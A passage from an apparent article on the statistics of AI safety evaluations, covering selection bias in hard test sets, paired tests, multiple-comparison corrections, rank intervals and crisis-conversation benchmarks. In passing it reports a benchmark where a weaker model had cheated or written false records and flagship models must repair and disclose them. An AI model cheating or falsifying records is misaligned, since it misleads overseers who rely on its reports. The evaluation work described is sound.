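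Grader mistakes have the same effect. In the previous section's example, only 18% of flagged replies were real failures. If an evaluator built a hard set from the flags without checking them, about four fifths of its prompts would be ones the model had handled acceptably. If the false flags were random, most would disappear when the model's new answers to the same prompts were graded. But if something in the prompt caused them, such as the name of a drug, they would recur, and the set would measure the grader's errors instead of the model's.

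The obvious remedy is to have people review each prompt before it enters the set. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) did this for a grammar test in 30 languages. Linguists wrote sentences to fool models, and two other linguists checked each sentence without seeing which models it had fooled. The checkers rejected about one in six. The writers had been paid only for sentences that fooled enough models, so they had a reason to submit doubtful ones. Reviewers of crisis prompts could likewise judge, before they learn which model failed, whether there is a clear standard for a good reply.

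### Fresh answers after selection

The easiest safeguard is to discard the answers that led to a prompt's selection and collect new ones for the score. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how reusing the old answers can inflate a result. Xu and colleagues studied whether a small open model, Qwen3-8B, could improve by training on its own answers to maths problems. One common measure of success is how many problems the trained model solves at least once, out of those the original model never solved in 128 attempts. They applied this measure to the model without training it. The model failed to solve 25 of 60 competition problems in its first 128 attempts at each, but solved 7 of those 25 in the next 128. By this measure, 28% of the unsolved problems would have appeared to become solvable.

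Across 110 such comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the average was 17.6%. Requiring two correct answers instead of one lowered it to 5.8%. Xu and colleagues got better results by pooling eleven separate runs of the untrained model, 1,408 answers per problem, and comparing each problem's later results with that baseline, using an exact test that allowed for the number of problems. When they held out each run in turn and treated it as a "trained" model, the test found no false improvements.

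A safety evaluator can make the same mistake in the other direction. Suppose model A answers the prompts in the Beta example once, and the evaluator keeps the prompts A passed to check that the next version hasn't got worse. If A answers them again, it fails 8.3% of them. Without this second run of A, the evaluator would mistake a similar failure rate in the next version for damage done by the update.

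Xu and colleagues also built a set of medium-difficulty problems in a way that avoids this issue. They gave the model eight attempts at each of 10,999 problems, found 1,611 with a success rate between 25% and 75%, and kept the 1,163 nearest the middle. They then gave the model 128 new attempts at each problem and used only those as the baseline. The average success rate moved from 52.2% to 55.2%. The shift is small because the selection cut off both extremes. The success rates of individual problems moved much more, and many fell outside the range that the eight attempts had suggested. A set made only of failures is selected from one extreme, so its average would move further.

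*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of how answers change when a company replaces one model version with another, selected benchmarks rather than individual prompts. It tried eleven public benchmarks on three models, with 30 random items per benchmark and ten answers per item, and looked for benchmarks with enough items that a model neither almost always passed nor almost always failed. It then discarded these trial answers and used either a random sample or all of the items from each chosen benchmark. Choosing a random item from a hard benchmark depends much less on one model's chance failures than choosing an item that the model has just failed.

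Sampling fresh answers does not remove the effect of stable weak spots, though. In the example, it lowers A's failure rate from 100% to 25%, while B's is still 10%. It also helps little at temperature 0, because a model mostly repeats the answer that got the prompt selected.

### Selection by several model families

If one model's failures distort the set, an evaluator can use several models from different developers. The Beta example can show how much this helps. Suppose that all models are equally safe and their weak spots are unrelated:

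| Rule for keeping a prompt | Share of prompts kept | Failure rate of a selecting model on fresh answers | Failure rate of any other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model failed it | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| At least one of five models failed it | 41% | 12% | 10% |
| At least two of five models failed it | 8% | 15% | 10% |

With five models, the disadvantage shrinks from 15 points to between 2 and 5. The example also shows that a set of prompts can be hard for every model only if models share weak spots. Here they share none, so a model that wasn't used to choose the prompts fails them no more often than usual. Real models share some weak spots, and including only prompts that two or three models failed favours those that are hard for many models.

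Selection is fair to all the selecting models if an evaluator keeps every prompt that at least one of them failed and scores the same answers. The set then contains every failure of every selecting model, so their ranking is exactly the same as on the full collection. Li and colleagues compared automatic graders on 245 hard items chosen this way. They were the items, out of 2,092, that at least one of seven graders had got wrong. A new model looks better than it should on such a set, because its failures on the discarded prompts don't count. With five selecting models in the Beta example, each would have a failure rate of 24% on its original answers, and an equally safe new model would have a rate of 10%.

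Phang and colleagues also suggested using a varied group of adversaries, which they expected to spread the penalty. They noted that this would not solve the problem of disputed labels, because every adversary they tried tended to select questions on which people disagreed.

### Leave-one-family-out checks

An evaluator can also measure how much the selection hurt each developer's models. The sentences in Burkert and colleagues' grammar test had to trick at least two of five models, one each from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. Burkert and colleagues left out the strongest models on purpose, so as not to build the test around the particular weaknesses of the leaders. They then checked each family as follows:

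1. They took one family, say Meta, and kept only the sentences that had tricked at least two of the other four models. These would have qualified without Meta's model.
2. They scored all models again on this smaller set. Everyone's score tended to rise, because the remaining sentences were easier.
3. They compared the average rise of Meta's models with the average rise of all the others. A larger rise for Meta means that the original selection had held its models down.

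Scores range from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect judgement), and the best model averaged only 0.36 on the full test. Meta's models gained 0.11 more than the rest, xAI's and DeepSeek's 0.07 more, and Google's 0.02 more, while OpenAI's gained 0.01 less. The xAI model that helped select the sentences was not on the leaderboard, so xAI's extra gain came entirely from later models in the same family. Using a developer's old model to build a hard test set may therefore also lower the scores of its newer models.

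Two-of-five selection therefore left a clear bias against three families, but little or none against the two whose models mattered most for the top of the table. The check is limited because it removes sentences from the finished test instead of repeating the whole selection without one family. It also cannot undo the small influence of two stronger models, from Google and OpenAI, that were used to break ties.

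Burkert and colleagues also showed that the hard set represents ordinary errors poorly. They tested five model configurations on 541 sentences that had passed the linguists' review but that at most one of the five selecting models had failed. GPT-5.5 scored 0.18 on the hard set and 0.90 on these easier sentences, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.30 and 0.91, so the gap between the two models shrank from 0.12 to 0.01. The easier set excludes every sentence that two or more selecting models failed, so scores on a random sample would probably be somewhat lower.

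Selection can also favour a model. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Japanese test of whether models refuse unethical medical requests. To ensure that the requests deserved refusal, it kept only those that at least two of five models had refused, which reduced 3,350 requests to 1,935. This filter discards some requests that most of the five answered but should have refused, so it could inflate the scores of models from the same families.

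Liu and colleagues looked for such an advantage by comparing 15 models from the five families with three models from outside them. On a safety scale from 1 to 10, the outside models averaged 6.17. Claude and GPT models scored far higher, at 8.81 and 8.75, but Qwen models were level with the outside models, and Gemini and DeepSeek models were about half a point below them. The difference between the two groups was not significant in a model-level test (*p* = 0.30). They conclude that the high scores more likely reflect real safety than familiarity.

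That may be right, but the evidence is thin. With only three outside models, the test could easily miss a real advantage, and the 95% interval for the difference, 0.03 to 2.11 points, only just includes values near zero. The comparison also can't distinguish a family that benefited from the selection from one that is simply safer. Burkert and colleagues' method handles this better because it compares each family with itself on two sets of prompts. Liu and colleagues could apply it by keeping only the requests that at least two of the other four models had refused. They acknowledge that an effect may remain and recommend using human reviewers or unrelated models for future selection.

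### Hard prompts that don't depend on failures

An evaluator can avoid the problem by making prompts difficult without first checking which ones models fail. Li and colleagues did this as a check on their 245 original items, which they describe as biased towards whatever current graders find difficult. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to put a small flaw in the better of two answers and to add correct statements to the worse one while keeping its main error. This worked in 139 of 288 attempts. Invented facts made up 62% of the errors in the original items and 28% in the new ones, while reversed logic made up 7% and 25%. A score on either set therefore depends on the mix of errors its construction happened to produce.

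Evaluators could also choose prompts by severity. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can find mistakes in medical reasoning, grades each case with a fixed rule based on how much of the reasoning the mistake disrupts and how critical the affected step is, not on whether models miss it. But the rule put 97.3% of the 6,500 test cases in the top two of its four grades, so it would hardly narrow the set down. For a crisis slice, an evaluator could use a stricter scale to choose prompts by how much harm a bad reply would do, and accept that good models may pass most of them.

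If the only available prompts are ones that models failed, an evaluator comparing two models can use equal numbers of prompts from each model's failures. In the Beta example, each model fails 25% of the prompts from its own half and 10% of those from the other's when it answers them again, so both score 17.5%. If all of B's failure probabilities were halved, A would still score 17.5% and B would score 8.75%, which is the correct ratio. This works only if the evaluator searched for both models' failures in the same pool of prompts and in the same way.

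## When a ranking of models on a slice can be trusted

The order of two models can depend on which model's failures were used to build the test set, or on how many answers each prompt gets. Even when neither affects the order and the grader makes no mistakes, chance can put the wrong model first. Suppose model A fails 4% of the time, model B fails 6% of the time, and each answers 50 prompts once. On average, A has two failures and B has three. If the failures are independent, A has fewer failures in 59% of trials, the two tie in 17%, and B has fewer in 24%.

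More prompts make this less likely, but only slowly. The 41% falls to 21% with 200 prompts per model, 8% with 500, and 5% with about 700. Even with 700, the gap would be statistically significant less than half the time. An 80% chance of a significant result requires about 1,900 prompts per model, which few crisis slices have.

### Comparing models prompt by prompt

Evaluators usually give every model the same prompts, so they can compare the models on each prompt and not only on their averages. Suppose A fails 5 of 100 prompts and B fails 11, and 3 of those failures are on the same prompts:

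| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 87 | 8 | 95 |
| A fails | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

On 90 prompts the two models got the same result, so those prompts don't help to decide which is safer. The exact McNemar test uses only the other ten. If the models were equally safe, each of the ten would be as likely to count against A as against B, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 2 to 8, in either direction, is

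*p* = 2 × (1 + 10 + 45)/2¹⁰ = 112/1,024 = 0.11.

Model B failed more than twice as often as model A, but the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. This isn't evidence that the models are equal either, because an approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from just below 0 to 12 percentage points.

An exact test that ignored the pairing would give *p* = 0.19. The benefit of pairing depends on how many failures the models share, even when the totals stay at 5 and 11:

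| Shared failures | Only A fails | Only B fails | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 11 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 0.03 |

Let *a* and *b* be the two failure rates and *s* the share of prompts that both models fail. The variance of the difference between the rates is then

Var = [ *a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*) − 2(*s* − *ab*) ] / *n*.

If the models' failures are unrelated, *s* is about equal to *ab*, so the last term is about zero and pairing doesn't help. In the example, *s* is 3% and *ab* is 0.55%, so pairing cuts the standard error from 3.8 to 3.1 points, the same reduction as using 50% more prompts. Pairing helps most when the two models fail on many of the same prompts, as two versions of one model often do, and little when they share few failures.

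The exact test also shows when a slice is too small to rank two models. If the models differ on only five prompts and the same model fails all five, *p* is 0.06, so a significant result requires at least six prompts on which they differ. In the triage test by You and colleagues, GPT Luna wrongly chose emergency care in 6 of 134 non-emergencies and GPT Sol in 3. This difference can't be significant, however many mistakes the models shared. If Luna also made all three of Sol's mistakes, the models would differ on only three prompts and *p* would be 0.25, and if they shared none, *p* would be 0.51.

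With several answers per prompt, an evaluator can average each model's scores on a prompt and count the prompts on which each model did better. This is a sign test, and the McNemar test is the special case with one answer per prompt. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sign test to check whether models do better when they reason for longer. Its benchmark has 240 tasks in which an AI agent works in a team and a teammate causes a problem. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 74.5 (±3.5) to 78.7 (±3.1). The improvement is statistically significant even though the two intervals overlap, because the model did better on 33 tasks and worse on only 10 (*p* < 0.001).

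The evidence for similar gains can differ in strength. In the same data, GPT-6 Astra gained 2.8 points, doing better on 27 tasks and worse on 13 (sign test, *p* = 0.04). Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 2.7 points, doing better on 40 and worse on 29 (*p* = 0.23). But a sign test does not account for the size of each change. It treats a rise in failures from 1% to 2% on one crisis prompt the same as a rise from 1% to 100% on another, so a report should give the average difference alongside the *p*-value.

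### The smallest difference a small set can rank

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how far apart two models must be before a small test ranks them reliably. They used the results of several hundred open models on four large tests of knowledge and reasoning. From each test they drew subsets of 10 to 1,000 questions (at most 200 from the smallest test), either at random or with one of four methods meant to pick informative questions. For pairs of models with a given gap on the full test, they counted how often the better model also scored higher on the subset. They call the smallest gap at which this happens at least 80% of the time the minimum detectable ability difference.

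With ten random questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, models had to be 20 points apart for the difference to be detectable. The best method for selecting questions brought this down to 3 points on MMLU, but the gap still had to be 6 points on another test, BIG-Bench Hard. Such methods also require the results of many earlier models on the full test. With about 250 questions, the detectable gap was around 2 points for every method, including random sampling.

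Small subsets were least reliable for ranking models of similar ability. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With 25 questions, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to rank two models reliably, and 51% of the pairs were no further apart than that. An evaluator therefore couldn't rely on more than half of the comparisons, although a subset might still order a pair just under the threshold correctly three times out of four. With 1,000 questions, most methods could detect a gap of 2 points, but 21% of the pairs were still too close.

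The point values don't carry over directly to safety slices, where scores are near 100% and vary less from sample to sample, but the binomial distribution gives equivalent values. If a model that fails 5% of the time is compared with a worse one on independent prompts, 50 prompts will rank them correctly 80% of the time only if the worse model fails at least about 10.5% of the time. With 250 prompts, a failure rate of about 7% is enough. A slice of 50 prompts is therefore large enough to detect a model that fails twice as often, but not to reliably detect one that fails 50% more often.

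### Why some small sets keep the order

Other studies found that small samples preserved a ranking well. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 chatbots as emotional companions, each in 500 conversations with simulated users, and compared rankings from random samples of the English conversations with the full ranking. Across 100 samples of 200 conversations, the rank correlation averaged 0.987, where 1 means the same order, and the lowest was 0.969.

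Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, ranked five open models on content moderation, or deciding whether to flag a text as unsafe. The items came from seven public benchmarks, about 200 from each, half harmful and half harmless. The models ranked in the same order as on the full set in 92% of samples with 50 items from each benchmark, and in all samples with 100 from each.

Wu and colleagues found something similar with random sets of only 40 of their tasks, which gave a Kendall's τ (a measure of rank agreement) of 0.88. Ndzomga (2026) explains in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that (τ + 1)/2 is the chance that a randomly chosen pair of models is in the right order, so these sets ordered about 94% of pairs correctly.

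| Study | Sample | Scores on the full test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yauney and colleagues, 32 similar models | 25 questions | mostly 27% to 40% | 51% of pairs too close to rank reliably |
| Wu and colleagues, 18 models, 6 of them at two settings | 40 tasks | 19 to 82 out of 100 | about 94% of pairs in the right order |
| Hu, 5 moderators | 350 items | 0.44 to 0.82 out of 1 | same order in 92% of samples |
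| Liu, Chai and colleagues, 28 chatbots | 200 conversations | 4.3 to 8.3 out of 10 | average rank correlation of 0.987 |

Larger samples explain part of the contrast, but the gap between the models' failure rates matters at least as much. On 50 prompts, the safer of two models scores better 94% of the time when their failure rates are 3% and 12%, but 59% of the time when the rates are 4% and 6%.

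*Safety-Flag* also ranks the same five models on the same items by calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence departs from its actual accuracy. Two of the models had nearly equal errors, 0.195 and 0.197. Even in samples of 150 items from each benchmark, the average rank correlation with the full set was only 0.946. If those two models swapped places in about half the samples and nothing else changed, the average would be 0.95.

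Models can be just as close on the failures that matter most for safety. Llama 3.1 8B came last in Hu's overall ranking because it flagged 85% of the harmless items. It missed 7.7% of the harmful items, while Gemma 2 9B, the overall leader, missed 7.5%. With about 700 harmful items, the standard error of that difference is roughly 1.4 points, so the data can't show which model misses fewer.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how often small models trained on different data rank the data in the same order as larger models do. They defined signal as the gap between the best and worst model divided by the average score, and noise as how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of training. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise explained 63% of the variation in how often the order held, while neither correlated much with it alone. Sampling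 prompts produces a different kind of noise, but the same reasoning applies. An evaluator should compare the gaps between models with the standard error of a difference before trusting their order.

The encouraging results need some caution because each sample is part of the full set it is compared with. The two rankings must therefore agree more as the sample grows, even if the full ranking is itself partly luck. A high rank correlation can also hide many swaps between neighbouring models. In *CompanionBench*, 20 of the 28 chatbots scored between 7.5 and 8.3 in English, while the worst scored 4.3. The low scorers are easy to rank and help keep the correlation high.

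The overall result doesn't extend to every slice either. One of the ten abilities in *CompanionBench* is "calibrated challenge", or disagreeing tactfully with a user when agreement would not help. For the median chatbot, it applied in only about 20% of the English conversations. The ranking on this ability needed at least 300 conversations to settle, of which only about 60 would be relevant, compared with about 200 conversations for the overall ranking. Rankings within single scenarios, which had 19 to 54 simulated users each, correlated with the overall ranking at 0.82 to 0.98, and the smallest scenarios tended to agree least. Liu, Chai and colleagues excluded acute crises on ethical grounds, so their results give no direct evidence about crisis slices.

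### Prompts that every model passes

A slice can't rank models if they all pass it. Of Wu and colleagues' 240 tasks, 28 were passed by at least 95% of the models and settings they ranked. Twenty-six of those tested whether an agent resists pressure to do something unsafe or reports a teammate's misconduct. All five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored 100% on reporting misconduct. An older open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 38% on the same tasks, so they can still separate weaker models.

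Item response theory, a branch of statistics that models test results, gives a measure of how much a prompt helps to rank models. If a model passes a prompt with probability *p*, the information from one answer is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*).

If a model passes a prompt with probability p, the product p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a prompt it passes half the time and 0.0099 for one it passes 99% of the time. It takes about 25 prompts of the second kind to add up to the value for one of the first.

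Ndzomga proposes ranking new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. Across the agent benchmarks he studied, this cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and kept the rankings largely intact. The method is a poor fit for most safety slices, because a slice that nearly every model passes would have few tasks in that range. One coding benchmark had only four such tasks out of 65, so he left it out of the main results. Ndzomga also found that rankings held up much better than score predictions when the test involved unfamiliar agent software.

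Wu and colleagues suggest replacing tasks that nearly every model passes. That makes sense for a leaderboard, but a safety evaluator has reason to keep them as a minimum standard. If every current model refuses to falsify a medical record, a new model that agrees to do it needs investigation, however well it ranks elsewhere. Prompts that both models pass drop out of a paired test, so they don't weaken it, but they do shrink the gap between overall failure rates. If two models pass 90 easy prompts and fail 20% and 60% of ten hard ones, their overall failure rates are 2% and 6%. It is clearer to report the easy prompts separately, with a required result and a list of every failure.

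When models score near the maximum, a few grading errors can also decide their ranking. Wu and colleagues read all 315 failed runs in the two safety areas and found that 19 were marked as failures only because of a grading error.

A perfect score may also hold only under the test's conditions. In another part of the benchmark, the agent takes over work in which a weaker model has already cheated or written a false record, and must repair the work and tell the team. The flagship models passed 81% of these tasks, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. Changing the situation this way can make a safety standard useful for ranking models again, without selecting prompts that particular models failed.

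### Many slices at once

A benchmark with many slices offers many chances to find a difference that isn't real. If two models are equally safe on 20 independent slices, and each test has a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Comparing many models has the same effect. The 28 chatbots in *CompanionBench* form 378 pairs. If all the chatbots were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about 19 significant differences.

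For small slices, 64% overestimates the chance of at least one false finding, because an exact test's false positive rate is often below 5%. When two models get different results on ten prompts, only a split of 9 to 1 or 10 to 0, in either direction, is significant. If the models are equally good, the probability of such a split is 2.1%. Across 20 such slices, the chance of at least one false finding is 35%, which is still too high to ignore.

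Several standard corrections account for testing many slices at once. Bonferroni's divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 20 slices needs a *p*-value of at most 0.0025. Holm's sorts the *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, until one fails. Both keep the chance of even one false finding to at most 5%, and Holm's never yields fewer findings than Bonferroni's. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is looser and keeps the expected share of false findings among all findings to at most 5%. It compares the *k*-th smallest *p*-value with 0.05 × *k*/20 and counts as findings all results up to the largest *p*-value that meets its threshold.

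Suppose four of the 20 slices have *p*-values below 0.05:

| *p*-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |

Without a correction the evaluator would report four differences. Bonferroni and Holm each leave one, and Benjamini-Hochberg leaves three.

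When failures are rare, strict corrections for multiple comparisons make real differences between models hard to detect. A Bonferroni correction across 20 slices lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025. To reach that threshold in an exact McNemar test, two models must differ on at least ten prompts, even if every difference favors the same model, compared with six without the correction. Many safety slices will never have that many. An evaluator who applies this correction to small slices may be almost certain to miss a real deterioration in one of them, which for safety is often a worse mistake than a false alarm.

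The evaluator can avoid this by naming the one or two most important slices before the test and correcting only for those. The other slices can serve as a screen, where the evaluator retests every difference that is significant without correction on new prompts and believes it only if the second test is significant in the same direction. With 20 slices and no real differences, the chance that any false finding passes both tests is about 2.5%. The second test has to be large enough to detect a real difference, though, or the evaluator will dismiss real problems.

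### Ranks with error bars

Numbering models from first to last implies more precision than most slices have. An evaluator can instead give each model a range of ranks. To find the range, the evaluator compares every pair of models, corrects for the number of comparisons, and counts how many models are significantly better than the given model and how many are significantly worse. If two of ten models are significantly better and three are significantly worse, the model's rank lies between third and seventh. When no pair differs significantly, every model's range runs from first to tenth, so the slice doesn't provide a ranking.

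Bootstrap intervals, which show how much each model's rank varies between resamples, are easier to compute but can mislead on safety slices. A model with no failures in the original test has none in any resample, so it always comes first or ties for first, even if the test had very few prompts.

Liu, Chai and colleagues group neighbouring chatbots into tiers when their 95% intervals overlap. In English, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 share the top tier. This is much better than a bare ranking, but the tiers can be too wide. If A's interval overlaps B's and B's overlaps C's, all three can share a tier even though A is clearly better than C. The intervals for GPT-6.1 Sol's two settings also overlapped, yet the paired difference between them was highly significant. A paired test is therefore the better guide for comparisons that matter.

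### Why the winner is usually overrated

First place is often less stable than the rest of a ranking. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 wordings of a task's instructions rather than 20 models, but the statistics are the same. It scored each wording on five random samples of questions. For the model Phi-3-mini, the rankings from samples of 200 maths questions had an average correlation of 0.91, but only 20% of pairs of samples agreed on the best wording, and three different wordings came first across the five samples. The poor wordings were easy to identify, but the good ones scored too close together to separate.

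The leader's score is also likely to be too good. Suppose ten models all have a true failure rate of 5%, and each answers 100 prompts. On average, the lowest observed failure rate among them is 2.0%. The model with that rate looks much safer than the average, but its expected failure rate on new prompts is still 5%. This is the same regression to the mean that occurs when an evaluator selects prompts that a model failed once, except that here the evaluator has selected a model. The effect is larger when the table has more models or uses fewer prompts.

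When models really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. An evaluator can estimate how much by comparing the spread of the scores with their standard error. Suppose ten models fail 6% of 100 prompts on average, and their observed rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of each rate is about 2.4 points. If sampling errors are independent between models, the variance of the true rates is about 3² − 2.4², or 3.4 after allowing for rounding, which is 37% of the observed variance. So only about 37% of a model's distance from the average is likely to be real. A winner with an observed rate of 2% would have an estimated true rate of

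6% − 0.37 × (6% − 2%) = 4.5%.

Du and colleagues tried a different remedy, choosing the option with the best lower confidence bound instead of the best average. This penalises options whose scores vary a lot between samples. The evidence that it helps is weak. Across 18 combinations of model, task and sample size, it did better than choosing by the average in six, worse in four and the same in eight.

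For failure rates, the equivalent is to choose the model with the lowest upper limit. When every model answers the same number of independent prompts, this is always the model with the fewest failures, but the method helps when the number of prompts differs. A model with no failures in 20 prompts has a one-sided 95% upper limit of 13.9%, while one with 3 failures in 300 has a limit of 2.6%. The second is the safer choice on this evidence, although the first has the better score.

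None of these adjustments replaces a second measurement. An evaluator who chooses a model because it ranked first should publish its failure rate on new prompts that were not used to choose it. When new prompts are scarce, the evaluator can choose the winner on one half of the slice and measure its failure rate on the other, but the choice will be less reliable and the interval wider.

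## Crisis conversations: how test design changes the result

A ranking from one test may not hold on another test of the same situation, because evaluators differ on what counts as a failure and on how they simulate the user. Four recent tests of how chatbots respond to people in crisis give very different impressions. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations, in which recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. In October, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, found that 35.3% of the time, models that had recognised a crisis still left out some of the help clinicians wanted.

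The other two tests are smaller. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) at the City University of New York and King's College London gave five models the same long conversation with one deluded user. Three of the models mostly went along with his delusions. In OpenAI's comparison, clinicians found fewer undesired replies from the October 2025 update of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o.

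| | Transluce | Rein and colleagues | Nicholls and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the user's messages | A simulator playing fictional users | Clinicians and crisis counsellors | A researcher in role-play | Not stated |
| Independent scenarios | At most 157 users | 718 conversations | 1 user, 16 test messages | Not stated (1,814 replies) |
| Models | 77 variants | 25 | 5 | 2 |
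| Length | About 20 messages on average | 1 user message (299 cases) or 3 to 5 (419 cases) | 0, 50 or 116 earlier turns | Not stated |
| Grader | Language models | Majority of three language models | People with psychology training | Psychiatrists and psychologists |
| What counts against a model | 14 behaviours, measured separately | Any item on a clinician's checklist that the final reply misses | Four risky behaviours, and the absence of four protective ones | A reply that clinicians find undesirable |
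| Uncertainty reported | No intervals with the headline rates | 95% intervals, models grouped in bands | Significance tests on 12 of the messages | No intervals |

### Different failures

Suppose a user who has hinted at suicidal thoughts asks for a story about a character who dies by suicide, and three models reply without encouraging suicide. The first writes the story and adds a crisis line number. It has helped with suicide-themed fiction, which Transluce counts as a concern, but it has also pointed the user to help. The second declines kindly and asks how the user is feeling, but names no service. It has written nothing harmful, yet it would lose marks in DistressBench if the checklist included a crisis line. The third returns an empty reply, which would pass a test that treats every refusal as safe, but Rein and colleagues would score it zero.

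Replies that mix help and harm are increasingly common, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), which reported on Transluce's results. Older models were more likely to produce harmful material without expressing concern. Many of the mixed replies would pass a test that only looks for a hotline but fail one that only looks for harmful material.

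Transluce avoids part of this problem by measuring 14 behaviours separately. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. Transluce identified the other seven, which are less clear-cut, during the evaluation. Suicide-themed creative writing is in this second group, so a reader who thinks adults should be free to write dark fiction could accept all of Transluce's measurements but disagree about how bad the results are.

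DistressBench combines its criteria into one score, the weighted share of checklist items that a conversation's final reply meets. Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 items, which clinicians weighted by importance. The best model scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. But the median model met 94.5% of the items about avoiding harmful content and only 46.0% of those about calming the situation down. An evaluator could use the same replies to argue either that chatbots are now fairly safe in a crisis or that they don't help much in one.

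Some of the shortfall also comes from how Rein and colleagues made the checklists. A language model wrote the first drafts from a fixed menu of seven topics, one of which was telling the user that the chatbot is not a clinician. Most checklists kept an item on this, and the median model met 8.3% of these items. Removing them raises models' scores by up to 3.9 points without changing the models' ranking.

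### What the 35% figure means

Rein and colleagues calculated the 35.3% from the replies that met every checklist item about recognising the crisis, about two thirds of the total. It is the share of those replies that missed at least one item about resources, such as a particular crisis service or safety step. A reply counted in the 35.3% could still have offered some help.

The share of conversations with at least one miss rises with the number of checklist items, just as any-failure-in-*K* rises with the number of answers. If a checklist had two resource items and a model met each of them 80% of the time, independently, it would miss at least one in 36% of conversations.

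To find out what the misses looked like, Rein and colleagues drew 200 of these conversations at random. In 94.5% of them the model had encouraged the user to contact some human help, such as a crisis line, a professional or a friend. It had offered none in the remaining 5.5%, with a 95% interval of 3.1% to 9.6%. Multiplying by 35.3% gives the rate among all the recognised crises:

0.055 × 0.353 = 1.9%.

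So models offered no route to human help in roughly 2% of the crises they recognised. That rate would still affect many people if it held in real use, but it is far below 35%. A language model did the first pass of this coding, and one of the researchers checked 20 of the 200 conversations.

The result also depends on which replies count. DistressBench grades only the last reply, on the grounds that it is the one the user is left with. In 21% of the sampled conversations with several turns, the model had offered human help earlier and did not repeat it at the end, though a person reading the whole conversation would still have seen the offer. On 41 conversations that clinicians had also graded, giving credit for any turn changed 13.5% of the verdicts, nearly all of them from "not met" to "met". The clinicians' grades agreed much more closely with the last-reply rule, but they had been told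 to grade the last reply, so this doesn't show which rule is better.

### Many conversations from few people

Transluce's 50,000 conversations provide less evidence than they appear to. They are spread over 77 model variants, so each variant has about 650, or about four with each of the 157 simulated users. If two conversations with the same user have a correlation of 0.5, the 650 are worth about 250 independent ones, and more conversations with the same users could not raise this above 314, however many were added.

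The difference matters most for the rarest failures. Suppose a variant never encourages suicide in its 650 conversations. If the conversations are independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.5% on its failure rate. But if each simulated user either always or never triggers the failure, the evaluator has only 157 independent results, and the limit rises to 1.9%. Neither limit applies directly to the public, because Transluce designed many of the simulated users as difficult edge cases.

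Repeating the same users lets Transluce compare models, versions and settings under the same conditions, which is impossible with real people. A few users are enough to detect a large difference between two models on those users, but they provide little evidence of how often either model fails with others.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) creates many test cases from each persona. The persona's background and personality stay fixed while a simulator plays it at several levels of distress, with and without a delusional explanation for the same symptoms. This is a good way to isolate the effect of the delusion, but it doesn't increase the number of different people simulated.

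Real transcripts have the same limitation. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests models on 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. If results from the same person's histories had a correlation of 0.5, the full set would provide about as much information as 35 independent histories.

DistressBench does better here, because clinicians wrote each of its 718 conversations separately. Every model answered each conversation three times, and Rein and colleagues resampled whole conversations to compute their intervals, so they didn't treat a model's 2,154 replies as separate scenarios. Most of the intervals are about one point either way. They don't report how many clinicians wrote the conversations, though, and if only a few did, and they had similar habits, the true uncertainty would be larger.

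### One user and 116 turns

The study by Nicholls and colleagues is at the opposite extreme. A researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that he lives in a computer simulation, in a conversation with an earlier version of GPT-5. The researchers then sent test messages to five models, using the transcript as history as if each model had written the chatbot's side. They sent 12 messages with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116 turns, and another four only with the full history. Each model replied once to each message in each condition, for a total of 200 replies.

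Raters who did not know which model had written a reply scored its risky behaviours from 0 to 3. The models fell into two groups:

| Model | Average risk score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 |

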